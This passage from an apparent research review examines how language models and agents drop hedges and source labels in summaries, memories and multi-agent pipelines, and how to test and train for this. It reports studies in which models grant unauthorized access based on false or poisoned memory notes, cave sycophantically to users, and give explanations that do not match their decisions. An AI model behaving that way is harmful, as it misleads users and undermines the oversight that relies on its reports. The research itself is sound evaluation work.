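It is less clear why the structured chains preserved the claims' meaning so much better. The labels may have helped, but the format also changed. A structured agent could fill in the claim field by copying, while a text-only agent had to write a summary, and the word "verified" may have encouraged it to correct or complete the claim. The researchers could have separated these explanations by testing a record that contained only the claim, but they did not test the components separately. No agent had to make a decision based on the claim, so the experiment also can't show whether the label affected how much weight the models gave the claim.

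*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two forms, giving the same source and doubt either in labelled lines ("SOURCE", "CERTAINTY") or in a bracketed aside. A model then compressed each note, along with several others, into a total of 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Haiku showed almost the same difference on a second set of 60 claims, for which Kwon had published a prediction beforehand.

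Padding the bracketed note with irrelevant words did not help. Stating the source and the doubt in full sentences worked about as well as using labels, so the benefit seems to come from making the marker explicit, which doesn't require a structured record. The labels did poorly when two sources disagreed, because the form had only one field for the source. Even labelled markers were often lost under such tight limits, sometimes because the model dropped the whole claim, which is less harmful than keeping the claim without its doubt.

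### Markers in an agent's memory

Long-term memory passes claims through several steps over time. A model writes a short note about a conversation, later steps may merge or rewrite the note, and an agent may act on it weeks later without seeing the conversation.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes record who made a claim. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user made a claim, such as that they lived in Seattle. In the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products.

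When the claim came from the weaker source, the models left it out 74.0% of the time. They stored it with its proper status in 8.2% of cases and upgraded it, giving it more authority than it deserved, in 17.8%. So when they stored such a claim, they upgraded it about two thirds of the time. A low upgrade rate can be misleading, because a model that stores almost nothing will also have one. When the researchers told the models to store the claim, the upgrade rate rose from 17.8% to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement by the user, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the models stored about the same number of claims.

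Zhan and colleagues then tested what agents do with a stored claim. They gave the same seven models a memory and a task that depended on it, such as updating the user's profile. The agent was supposed to act only if the user had made the claim.

| Form of the memory | Acted when it should not have | Acted correctly when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source mentioned in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
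| Claim alone, with a separate label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source mentioned, with a separate label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

A marker can thus survive intact and still have little effect. Mentioning the source in the text reduced wrong actions by only about ten points, while a separate label prevented most of them without making the agents more reluctant to act when they should. However, the labels had an advantage over most uncertainty markers because they indicated what an agent may do with a claim. They classed memories as "authorized", "attested" or "unendorsed", whereas a label such as "unverified" leaves the agent to work out what it may do.

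The word "unverified" was less effective in the access decisions tested in *Manufactured Confidence*. Adding it to a false note about an administrator reduced unauthorized access from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. The tasks and models differ from those of Zhan and colleagues, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the wording of the labels alone.

The same paper tested what commercial memory products do to markers. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact in 12 attempts, but it turned "rumor has it" claims into plain facts in 11 of 12. It also removed the speaker from all 12 claims that had one, though it kept the original message alongside. Two other products, mem0 and LangMem, stored all five versions of a casual remark as confident facts. The paper presents this as a loss of hedging, but remarks such as "Alice got bumped up to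 admin yesterday" contain no hedge. Here mem0 and LangMem lost only the information that the claim was somebody's passing comment.

Repeated rewriting appears to do much more damage. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested whether Gemma and Qwen kept the distinction between planned, uncertain and completed events when writing memories. In the first drafts, Gemma changed this status in 15.8% of memories and Qwen in 12.0%. For example, a woman who "aspires" to establish a sports academy was recorded as "actively building" one. By the fourth round of rewriting, the figures were 78.1% and 92.6%. If errors had occurred independently at the initial rates in each of the five steps, the figures would have been only 58% and 47%. But the set of memories and the models' settings also varied between rounds, so the rise can't all be attributed to rewriting.

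Some newer designs try to prevent this by storing the evidence separately from the claim. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, link every stored claim to the exact passage that supports it, and *MoM* (2026) records each memory's provenance and current status. Jin and colleagues' system averaged 48.3 on one benchmark of questions about long conversations, against 40.7 for the best earlier system, but they did not measure whether hedges or source labels survived.

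### Checking early or at the end

Singh and Pawar (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Snowball* that a single check on the final output comes too late to catch earlier errors, although they studied wrong numbers and not lost uncertainty markers. They inserted 346 false figures into the first output of a four-agent pipeline that turned company filings into reports. In their example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. An analyst agent calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, a writer agent attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and a reviewer agent, which has no access to the filings, approves the result.

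Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors survived. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, but checks after every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. The check at the first handoff alone detected 75.4% of the errors, and all three together detected 76.9%.

According to Singh and Pawar, checks at the handoffs worked better than a final check because each agent turns a simple figure into something harder to verify. Without the filings, GPT-4o spotted 72.0% of the errors in the first output and 50.9% in the last. This explains some of the difference, but the comparison was also uneven, because the handoff checks sent corrections to the next agent while the final check could only report errors. In a separate experiment, a program that compared the final report with reference figures still detected 67.1% of the errors, so a final check that could send the report back might have removed many more.

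They also offer a formula that predicts survival by multiplying the shares of errors that escape each check. The shares are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, which gives 10.6%, compared with the 16.2% they measured. Multiplying is valid only if each share is calculated from the errors that got past the previous check, and these shares are not. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by the third check, so it had few left to find, and the 89.3% overstates how often errors in finished prose go undetected.

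Their advice to check early probably applies even more strongly to uncertainty markers. A false figure may clash with other figures in a report, but a reader who sees only "the bridge closed on 4 March" can't tell that the source said "may have closed". Finding the missing marker requires the original source, which is easiest to consult when a model first rewrites the claim.

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a program that makes this comparison whenever a model writes a memory. It uses word lists, which work well for negation because English has few ways of saying "not". On text that was not used to build them, the lists caught 94% of negations, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Liu and Zhao tested three models as checkers, and the models approved between 59% and 90% of the memories that the conversation did not support. Labelled fields make part of the job easier, since a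 program can compare a "certainty" field before and after a handoff without recognizing every possible hedge.

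## How can one test whether a model uses a marker?

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a marker by showing it the same claim with different markers, such as the tags "confirmed" and "unverified", and checking whether its response changes. The result is only informative if nothing else in the input changes and the experimenter knows what probability the model gave the claim beforehand.

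### Measure the model's own answer first

The experimenter first asks each question many times without the passage, in separate conversations, and counts the answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) collected 21 such answers per model for each of 240 short moral dilemmas. Even 21 identical answers don't prove that a model is certain, because a model that gives the other answer 13% of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 tries.

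Models also change their answers for no apparent reason. Huang and Zhang showed eleven commercial models an earlier answer followed by a user's objection. In the control, they deleted only the objection. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time in the control. Without the control, changes like these would have looked like responses to the objection.

Choosing questions by the model's answers creates a similar problem. If the model gives a rare answer by chance, it will probably return to its usual one next time, whatever the passage says. The experimenter should therefore use one batch of answers to choose the questions and a fresh batch to measure the model's own confidence.

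### Change only the marker

The next step is to write pairs of passages that differ only in the marker, such as "Confirmed: the bridge closed on 4 March" and "Unverified: the bridge closed on 4 March".

*Hearsay or Fact?* shows how small the change can be. Models read a description of a scene and estimated how likely a statement about it was to be true. In separate requests, they made the estimate again with one extra sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, the extra sentence moved the estimate in the right direction by significantly less when it began "Someone said that". The difference in those 13 ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Before the main runs, the study set 5 points as the smallest difference that would matter, so some of these effects are probably real but too small to be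 important.

Both passages must also name the same answer, because merely mentioning an answer can make a model more likely to give it. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of questions in African languages, controlled for this in one experiment by naming the same wrong answer in every version of the prompt. The instructions must match too, including any request to consider the tags.

### Cross the marker with confidence and truth

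The pairs should cover claims the model believes, claims it disbelieves and claims it has no view on. Each group should include true and false claims. With two markers, this makes twelve combinations.

The experimenter can assign the markers but not the model's confidence, which depends on the question. Every question appears with both markers, so differences between questions can't explain the marker's effect. But they could explain part of the apparent effect of confidence, since the questions a model is sure about may also be easier or more familiar.

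A test needs true claims as well as false ones, because a model that distrusts everything does very well on false ones. In *Manufactured Confidence*, five models made access decisions with a stored note available. Warning them that the note was unreliable, and telling them to refer the request to someone else if the decision depended on it, eliminated wrongly granted access. But when the note was correct, the same instruction made every model refer every request, which a test with only false notes would have missed. The milder label "unverified" caused needless referrals in 0% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

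Truth and confidence are hard to separate because models are usually right when they are confident. To find true claims that a model firmly disbelieves, the experimenter has to look for its confident mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) divides questions by whether the model first answered correctly. It then measures how often the model abandons right answers when a user objects without evidence, and how often it corrects wrong ones when given evidence. This separates bad changes from good ones, but the two groups of questions also receive different kinds of feedback. A test of markers should use both tags with both groups.

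Accuracy is a poor measure in this design because trusting the tag doesn't improve it if half of the "confirmed" claims are false. The test has to measure how much the tag changes the model's response instead. Each passage also needs a new conversation, or the model might learn that the tags don't indicate whether a claim is true. A second set of questions, in which confirmed claims are usually true, can show whether using the tags improves accuracy.

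Invented facts, such as the budget of a fictional agency, are useful for testing claims the model can't have learned in training. The model may still assign a higher probability to a budget of $11 billion than to one of $9 trillion. Writing two values for each invented fact and swapping the tags between them controls for this difference. Invented facts are not true or false outside the test, so obscure real statistics are better for checking whether a claim's truth affects the model's answer when the model has little information about the subject.

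### Controls

A difference between "confirmed" and "unverified" could still have several causes. Each control in the table tests a different one.

| Control | Example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | "The bridge closed on 4 March." | Only one of the tags has an effect |
| Meaningless tag of equal length | "Catalogued: the bridge closed on 4 March." | Any label would change the answer |
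| Reversed marker | "No longer unverified: the bridge closed on 4 March." | The model reacts to a keyword and not to its meaning |
| Marker far from the claim | "Unverified" at the top of the page, with the claim three paragraphs later | The model uses a tag only when it is next to the claim |
| Marker on another claim | "Unverified: a café opened nearby. The bridge closed on 4 March." | The tag makes the model doubt everything on the page |
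| Paraphrase | "Nobody has checked this report: the bridge closed on 4 March." | The effect belongs to one particular word |
| Opposite claim | "Unverified: the bridge stayed open on 4 March." | The tag pushes the model toward one answer, such as "closed" |

The meaningless tag matters because text can affect a model's answer without giving any reason for that answer. When Huang and Zhang put a model's own explanation before its answer, some models became slightly less likely to drop the answer after an objection. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but contained no argument, had much of the same effect. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) used a similar control with models that read images of news pages. Changing the outlet's name or web address affected how credible some models found a page, but changing the byline or page design almost never had a significant effect, so the models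 were not responding to just any change on the page.

The models in *Manufactured Confidence* granted access when a note falsely stated that someone was an administrator. This might have been a general tendency to say yes, so *Manufactured Confidence* also tests the opposite claim, with a note falsely stating that an administrator had only basic access. All three models tested on this note refused requests they should have granted, so a tendency to say yes can't explain the results.

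Paraphrases can show that an apparently single ability is really two. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the model's answer. How much models gave in to one group was almost unrelated to how much they gave in to the other, with an average correlation of −0.01. They found a weaker version of the same result with a fixed set of paraphrases and 80 new dilemmas. Similarly, a model might respond well to "unverified" and badly to "reportedly", so a test of one word supports a conclusion only about that word.

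### A worked example

The adoption rates below are invented figures for two models, A and B. "Disagrees" means that the model gave a different answer before reading the passage.

| | "Confirmed" | "Unverified" | Effect in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no view | 95% | 60% | 35 | 2.54 |
| Model A, disagrees | 50% | 20% | 30 | 1.39 |
| Model B, no view | 78% | 78% | 0 | 0 |
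| Model B, disagrees | 35% | 35% | 0 | 0 |

Both models adopt about 56% of the claims overall, so their average adoption rates would not show that Model B does not use the tag. Model B is still less likely to adopt claims that contradict its own answers, which could be mistaken for careful judgement in a test that did not include both tags.

The tag's effect on Model A in percentage points is nearly the same whether the model has no view or disagrees, but in log-odds the effect is almost twice as large when the model has no view. Replacing "unverified" with "confirmed" multiplies the odds of adoption by 12.7 when the model has no view (first row) and by 4 when it disagrees (second row).

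A logistic regression puts these comparisons into one equation:

log-odds of adoption = b₀ + b₁ × marker + b₂ × disagreement + b₃ × marker × disagreement

Here "marker" is 1 for "confirmed" and 0 for "unverified", and "disagreement" is 1 if the model disagrees and 0 if it has no view.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Log-odds of adopting an unverified claim when the model has no view | 0.41 | 1.27 |
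| b₁ | Effect of "confirmed" when the model has no view | 2.54 | 0 |
| b₂ | Effect of disagreement on an unverified claim | −1.79 | −1.88 |
| b₃ | Change in the marker's effect when the model disagrees | −1.15 | 0 |

Under the additive hypothesis, Model A adds the marker's evidence to its own confidence, so b₃ would be zero. A shift of 2.54 would then raise adoption from 20% to 76% when the model disagrees, but adoption rises only to 50%. Model A therefore seems to give the marker less weight when it disagrees with the claim.

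The negative b₃ could instead come from mixing very different questions, without any change in how the model treats the tag. Suppose that nothing can move Model A on 43% of the questions where it disagrees, and that it adopts 35% of the unverified claims on the others. If "confirmed" adds the same 2.54 on those others, their adoption rate rises to 87%. Averaged over all the questions, adoption then rises from 20% to 50%, as in the table.

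A better regression therefore replaces "disagreement" with the model's measured confidence in each claim and gives each question its own baseline. A convenient measure of confidence is the log-odds of the claim against the answer the model would otherwise give, which is zero when the model assigns both the same probability. Then b₂ is the weight the model still gives its own confidence, and an ideal reasoner would have a b₂ of 1 and a b₃ of 0. A nonzero b₃ means that the marker changes this weight, much as tool results did in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. This interpretation requires repeated random samples of the model's answers or direct access to its probabilities.

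The rate at which a model changes its answers is ambiguous unless one also measures how confident the model was in them beforehand. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes that this rate combines how strongly the model initially preferred the truth and how far the prompt pushed it. In Huang and Zhang's results, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion than in the control, but the difference was 91.7 points on the ten dilemmas where its own answers were most divided. A test with more such dilemmas would have made the same model look far more easily swayed.

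Log-odds are infinite when a model adopts a claim in every run or in none. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding half a count to both the adoptions and the refusals. With 200 runs, the highest possible value is about 6.0, so the log-odds can't increase further for a claim the model already adopts in every run.

### Measure three outcomes

A marker can affect the answer a model chooses, the certainty it expresses and what it decides to do. The experimenter should measure these in separate requests, because stating a probability first might change the model's decision.

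The model's chosen answer is the easiest measure to score, but it doesn't show small changes and it depends on the form of the question. Huang and Zhang found that objections made models more likely to say "no", whether "no" meant that an action was acceptable or that it was wrong. Testers should therefore ask whether the bridge is open in half of the prompts and whether it is closed in the other half.

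Expressed certainty can reveal smaller changes. The simplest method is to ask for a probability, but models often give values near 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for a marker to move them. *Hearsay or Fact?* instead asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them. This reduced the share of extreme values in all 15 combinations, by 6.5 to 39.1 points. But it also made some models respond much less to the new information, so the format needs a trial run before the main test. A requested number also doesn't show what users would read, so the experimenter should separately collect ordinary replies and score their wording.

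Asking the model for a decision can test whether the marker matters in practice, as long as the right choice depends on the marker. Suppose a detour adds 20 minutes to a trip, and a driver who arrives at a closed bridge loses 60. The driver should take the detour if the chance of closure is above one in three. In the report's earlier example, an unverified post raised the probability of closure to 17% and an official notice raised it to 95%, so a good model would recommend the detour only after the notice. If the detour added only 5 minutes, it would be the right choice in both cases, and the decision would not show whether the model had used the marker. The options should also include checking with the highways authority, so that the model can seek more evidence instead of having to pick a route.

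A model's explanation cannot substitute for any of these outcomes. In *Manufactured Confidence*, a note said that someone was "reportedly" an administrator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the weak evidence in 18 of the 19 explanations it gave for granting access, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never did in theirs. The explanations suggest that only Sonnet noticed the hedge, but all three models granted access as often as when the note was a plain statement.

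### Scoring the wording

The chosen answer and the decision are easy to score automatically, but scoring the certainty expressed in ordinary prose requires judgement. One approach is to give a judge model a checklist of errors. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write 30 questions for evaluating summaries, six of them about certainty. Those six include whether the summary omits hedges such as "may", whether it adds words such as "proves", and whether it turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10.

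Their full method judged faithfulness better than a single prompt did. With a large Qwen model as the judge, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts) rose from 76.7% to 81.6% for answers based on retrieved documents and from 70.1% to 74.9% for summaries. The full method used a small neural network, trained on human labels, to combine the scores. When the judge model combined them instead, the figures were 77.2% and 74.3%. So the checklist accounted for most of the gain on summaries, but the trained network accounted for nearly all of the gain on answers based on retrieved documents. The human labels covered faithfulness in general, so these figures don't show how well the six certainty questions work.

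Those questions also need editing before anyone uses them to test markers. Four ask whether the summary has a fault, and two ask whether it matches the source. If the judge takes the wording literally, a good summary will get low scores on the first four and high scores on the other two, and Sheth and colleagues average the scores within each group of questions. Only one question would clearly detect a summary that is too cautious. The list needs questions about added hedges, and a high score should mean the same thing on every question.

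Another approach is to have a judge compare the certainty of two texts, as Belem and colleagues did to measure certainty distortion. They validated their judge only on pairs that make the same claim, so it would need a new validation before scoring answers to questions. Like the first, this validation would need to include pairs with no difference in certainty.

Human ratings are an unreliable standard for validation. Belem and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of only about 0.25, whereas *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists 0.67 and 0.57 from earlier research in which people rated the certainty of 2,200 scientific findings. The tasks probably explain much of the gap. People can more easily agree that "may" is less certain than "proves" across unrelated findings than agree on which of two near-identical paraphrases is firmer. Averaging ratings from more people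 improves reliability. If 0.25 is roughly the reliability of one rater, a standard formula puts the reliability of a ten-rater average at about 0.77. A judge model should therefore have to match the average of many people's ratings, since agreement with a single annotator is weak evidence that the model judges well.

### Count omissions and excessive hedging

A summary that leaves out the bridge closure needs its own category, because it neither keeps the word "unverified" nor states the claim without it. Excluding such cases can make a model that omits most doubtful claims look better than it is, while counting them as inflation treats an omission as a false statement. When omissions are counted in the total, Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions in *Possible or Definite?* kept only 11% of the conditions at their original level of certainty under the plain prompt. The experimenter should decide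 in advance which claims a summary has to include.

The score must also penalize unnecessary doubt. Suppose a document contains 50 confirmed claims and 50 unverified ones. A model that states all 100 as facts makes 50 inflation errors. A model that puts "possibly" before all 100 makes none, so it would get a perfect score if only inflation counted. But neither model's readers can tell the confirmed claims from the unverified ones. If both errors count equally, the two models score the same, with 50 errors each. A hospital might reasonably penalize one error more than the other, but it should still report the two rates separately, because a single total would not show which error a model tends to make.

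## Why do models neglect markers, and what corrects it?

Models may neglect uncertainty markers for several plausible reasons, but researchers have tested only some of them by changing a model or its training. A toy model rewarded for following hints began to follow a source that carried no information. In two small language models, disabling a few weights behind deference to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. The evidence for two other proposed causes, writing habits and people's dislike of hedged answers, is mostly correlational. Training can teach a model to use credibility labels, or a program outside the model can weigh the sources instead, but both fixes depend on labels or estimates that may be wrong.

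### Writing habits

A model that has learned from millions of news stories may write firmly whenever it writes news. The news rewrites in Belem and colleagues' study fit this explanation, but they don't show that the models learned the habit from their training text, and human journalists changed certainty much less often than the models did. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how much they hedge, then comparing the summaries the two copies write.

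Writing habits also can't explain why a model that answers a factual question repeats a search result with the tag "Low" reliability.

### Preferences for unhedged answers

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences. People choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged responses, the chatbot may learn to leave hedges out.

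Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias by first comparing versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained on preferences did the opposite. They then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Finally, they examined the four preference datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people seem to have favored plain statements over emphatic ones too, a bias that would encourage a model to delete "may" but not to add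 "definitely".

The reward model's bias looks much stronger than people's. The difference between two texts' reward scores usually represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies odds of about 360 to 1. But the scores may exaggerate the bias, because the openings contained no answers, unlike most of the texts that people had compared.

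People may also have rejected hedged responses because they were worse. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chatbots and similar models, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the answers that expressed certainty. Someone who preferred correct answers would therefore have rejected more of the hedged ones. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* avoided this problem by adding hedges to otherwise unchanged answers, and one of its judge models still rated the hedged versions much less favorably.

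All of this evidence is about old models and the hedges they put in their own answers. To show that preferences also make a model drop a source's hedges, someone would have to retrain the model without the bias and test its summaries.

### Rewards for following hints

The small models that Guo and colleagues tested moved toward a predictor's answer even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. The researchers had no access to intermediate versions of these models, so they trained a tiny model to see how training could produce this behavior.

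The experiment used 800 invented questions, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, the model learned how probable each answer was, both without a hint and after a hint from one of two sources. The weak source was right 25% of the time, no better than chance, so its hints should not have changed the hinted answer's log-odds. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, so its hints should have raised those log-odds by 1. By the end of this phase, the model had learned both adjustments almost exactly.

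In the second phase, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint and whether or not the answer was correct. They also penalized it for moving far from what it had learned. The best strategy under these rules is to add another 1.67 to the log-odds of any hinted answer. An answer with a probability of 25% should stay at 25% after a hint from the weak source, but this strategy raises it to 64%. After a hint from the strong source, it should rise to 47.5% but instead rises to 83%.

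The model started to follow the weak source, though it still followed the strong one more. Equal rewards can therefore make a model respond to an uninformative source, but they don't explain why the real models responded so little to differences in stated reliability. The best strategy under equal rewards raises the influence of both sources by the same amount, so the difference between them remains. Either other training weakened the real models' response to stated reliability, or they never learned to use it.

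The second phase also changed the model's answers to questions without hints, although it included no such questions. This side effect made the two sources persuasive on the same questions, much as the dog and the friend were in the real models. Correcting for it lowered the correlation between the model's responses to the two sources from about 0.80 to 0.32.

The resemblance to real models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guo and colleagues chose which stage of training to analyze partly for that resemblance. They also say the experiment does not establish why real models follow hints. Ordinary training isn't designed to reward following hints, and it is unclear how often it does so by accident.

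### Shared machinery

Shapira and colleagues edited the weights of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it gave up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. They then estimated how much setting each weight in the main layers to zero would reduce the likelihood of these responses. They excluded weights that seemed important for ordinary questions and instructions, and of the billions in each model, set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated reductions.

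On new questions with the same kinds of user statement, the rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made almost no difference. The models did about as well as before on most general tests, including one that required learning the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

None of the 512 examples mentioned an expert, a textbook or any other outside source, but the models became less responsive to endorsements from such sources too. The table shows how much an endorsement moved the log-odds of the endorsed answer before and after the change.

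| Model and endorsed answer | User, before | User, after | Reliable source, before | Reliable source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correct | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Llama, wrong | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen, correct | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Qwen, wrong | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, the effect of a reliable source's corrections fell by 53%, while the effect of its errors fell by 40%. Llama also lost most of the small distinction it had made between sources. When the endorsed answer was wrong, a reliable source originally moved Llama 0.90 further than the user did, but only 0.25 further afterwards. Qwen kept most of its much larger distinction, which fell from 8.60 to 6.49.

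The researchers then selected weights again using only examples with reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

This is good evidence that some weights support both deferring to users and updating on reliable sources. It is not evidence that this overlap causes models to neglect markers, since Qwen treated the user and reliable sources very differently with those weights intact. The result matters more for fixing the neglect than for explaining it, because making a model harder to persuade can also make it harder to correct.

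### Training models to use credibility labels

Instructions to preserve certainty, prompts to rate sources first, and structured records all help somewhat, but developers have to add them to every system. Training could make models use markers by default. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use credibility labels on retrieved text, an approach they call credibility-aware generation.

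The researchers first checked whether models would use such labels without being trained to. One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. For each question, a real article supported the right answer, and fake articles written by language models supported wrong ones. The researchers put "High", "Medium" or "Low" credibility before each article. They rated the article's relevance and the reliability of its source, downgraded old articles where dates mattered, and used the lower rating as the label. Fake articles always had low source reliability.

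Pan and colleagues' results seem more mixed than their conclusion that even ChatGPT was not very sensitive to the labels. When half of the articles were fake, the labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 34.0% to 60.4%, but LLaMA 2 7B's only from 22.5% to 25.4%. On one set of questions that required combining several documents, the labels lowered LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 17.6%.

The training data took three steps to make:

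1. A search program scored how well each document or sentence matched the question and sorted the scores into high, medium and low. Models therefore practiced with labels on whole documents and on single sentences.
2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of the answer that referred to both the content and the credibility of the text. It had the correct answer because the researchers did not trust it to weigh the labels by itself.
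3. The explanation replaced the original answer, and the model learned to produce it from the question and the labelled text.

The paper gives a total of about 15,000 examples, but the datasets it lists add up to 27,440, or 14,888 without the largest, a set of medical questions. The researchers trained LLaMA 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B. As a control, they trained LLaMA 2 7B on a version of the data with the original answers and no labels. The table shows accuracy on the news questions.

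| Model | Labels in the test? | Half fake | Two thirds fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, untrained | No | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| ChatGPT, untrained | Yes | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, untrained | Yes | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, control training | Yes | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, credibility training | Yes | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | Yes | 51.5% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B, credibility training | Yes | 67.9% | 64.0% |

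("Untrained" means without the researchers' extra training.)

Credibility training almost doubled LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy, but so did the control training, which never mentioned credibility. In these two settings, the gain seems to have come from practice at answering questions from documents. When three quarters of the articles were fake, the credibility-trained model did better than the control. It scored 44.2%, while the control scored 38.3% in one table and about 42% in another. Mistral's gain was larger, but it had no control for comparison.

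The method worked better when the labels mainly showed relevance or age. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, the 7B model reached 50.9%, against 37.2% for the control. On questions about recent events, with outdated articles mixed in, it reached 82.6%, against 58.9%. This fits the training labels, which measured only relevance. A model could do well on them by learning that "High" marks a passage likely to contain the answer, but that would help only partly with a relevant article from an untrustworthy source. The control also lacked the explanations, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the labels contributed by themselves.

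Better labels improved the 7B model's accuracy. When the researchers marked the passages that supported the answer as high and all others as low, accuracy rose by an average of 14.4 points across three datasets, and from 34.0% to 62.6% on the hardest one.

Schuster and colleagues had the narrower aim of training models not to be swayed by repeated tables, but they set a target for exactly how much the repetition should count, which was zero. One could train models on uncertainty markers similarly, using pairs of documents that differ only in a word such as "unverified" and a target for how much the answer should change.

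### Training a model to voice its own uncertainty

Training can also teach a model to express its own confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked each model a question ten times and measured how often each answer agreed with the others. They converted this agreement into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "certain" for over 90%, and added it to the answer. They then trained the model to produce these hedged answers directly. This needed no outside judgement of which answers were correct.

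The score measures how well the model's wording matches its confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked for expressions of uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two sets of questions from other sources, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Some answers are odd, such as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which may reflect the model's confidence but doesn't give the user a better answer.

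The method is designed to leave the model's beliefs unchanged, so it can't correct a failure to weigh a source's reliability. If a model repeated the unverified post about the bridge in all ten samples, the procedure would attach "certain" to the claim. This training would be more useful after a model had learned to account for the word "unverified", because the model's hedges would then convey some of the post's unreliability. Summaries would still need different training, because they should preserve the level of certainty expressed in the source.

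### Weighing sources outside the model

If a model weighs sources badly, a program can weigh them instead. The simplest way is to delete documents with low labels before the model sees them, though this can remove useful documents too. In Pan and colleagues' tests, deletion worked better than showing the labels when ChatGPT answered questions about recent events (76.9% compared with 67.3%), but worse when three quarters of the news articles were fake (29.1% compared with 40.8%).

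Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, keep the documents from each source separate. In their system, RA-RAG, a language model answers the question once for each source, using only that source's documents, and a program combines the answers by a weighted vote. To set the weights, the program compares the sources with one another on a set of test questions:

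1. It gives every source the same weight.
2. For each question, it takes the answer with the most total weight as correct.
3. It estimates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions on which the source has nothing relevant. The new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the weights settle.

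In one example with six sources, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, one with 0.89 gave November 2017, and the other three gave no answer. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018. The weights of the first two sources, 0.56 and 0.92, add up to 1.48, which is less than the third source's weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly chose 2017.

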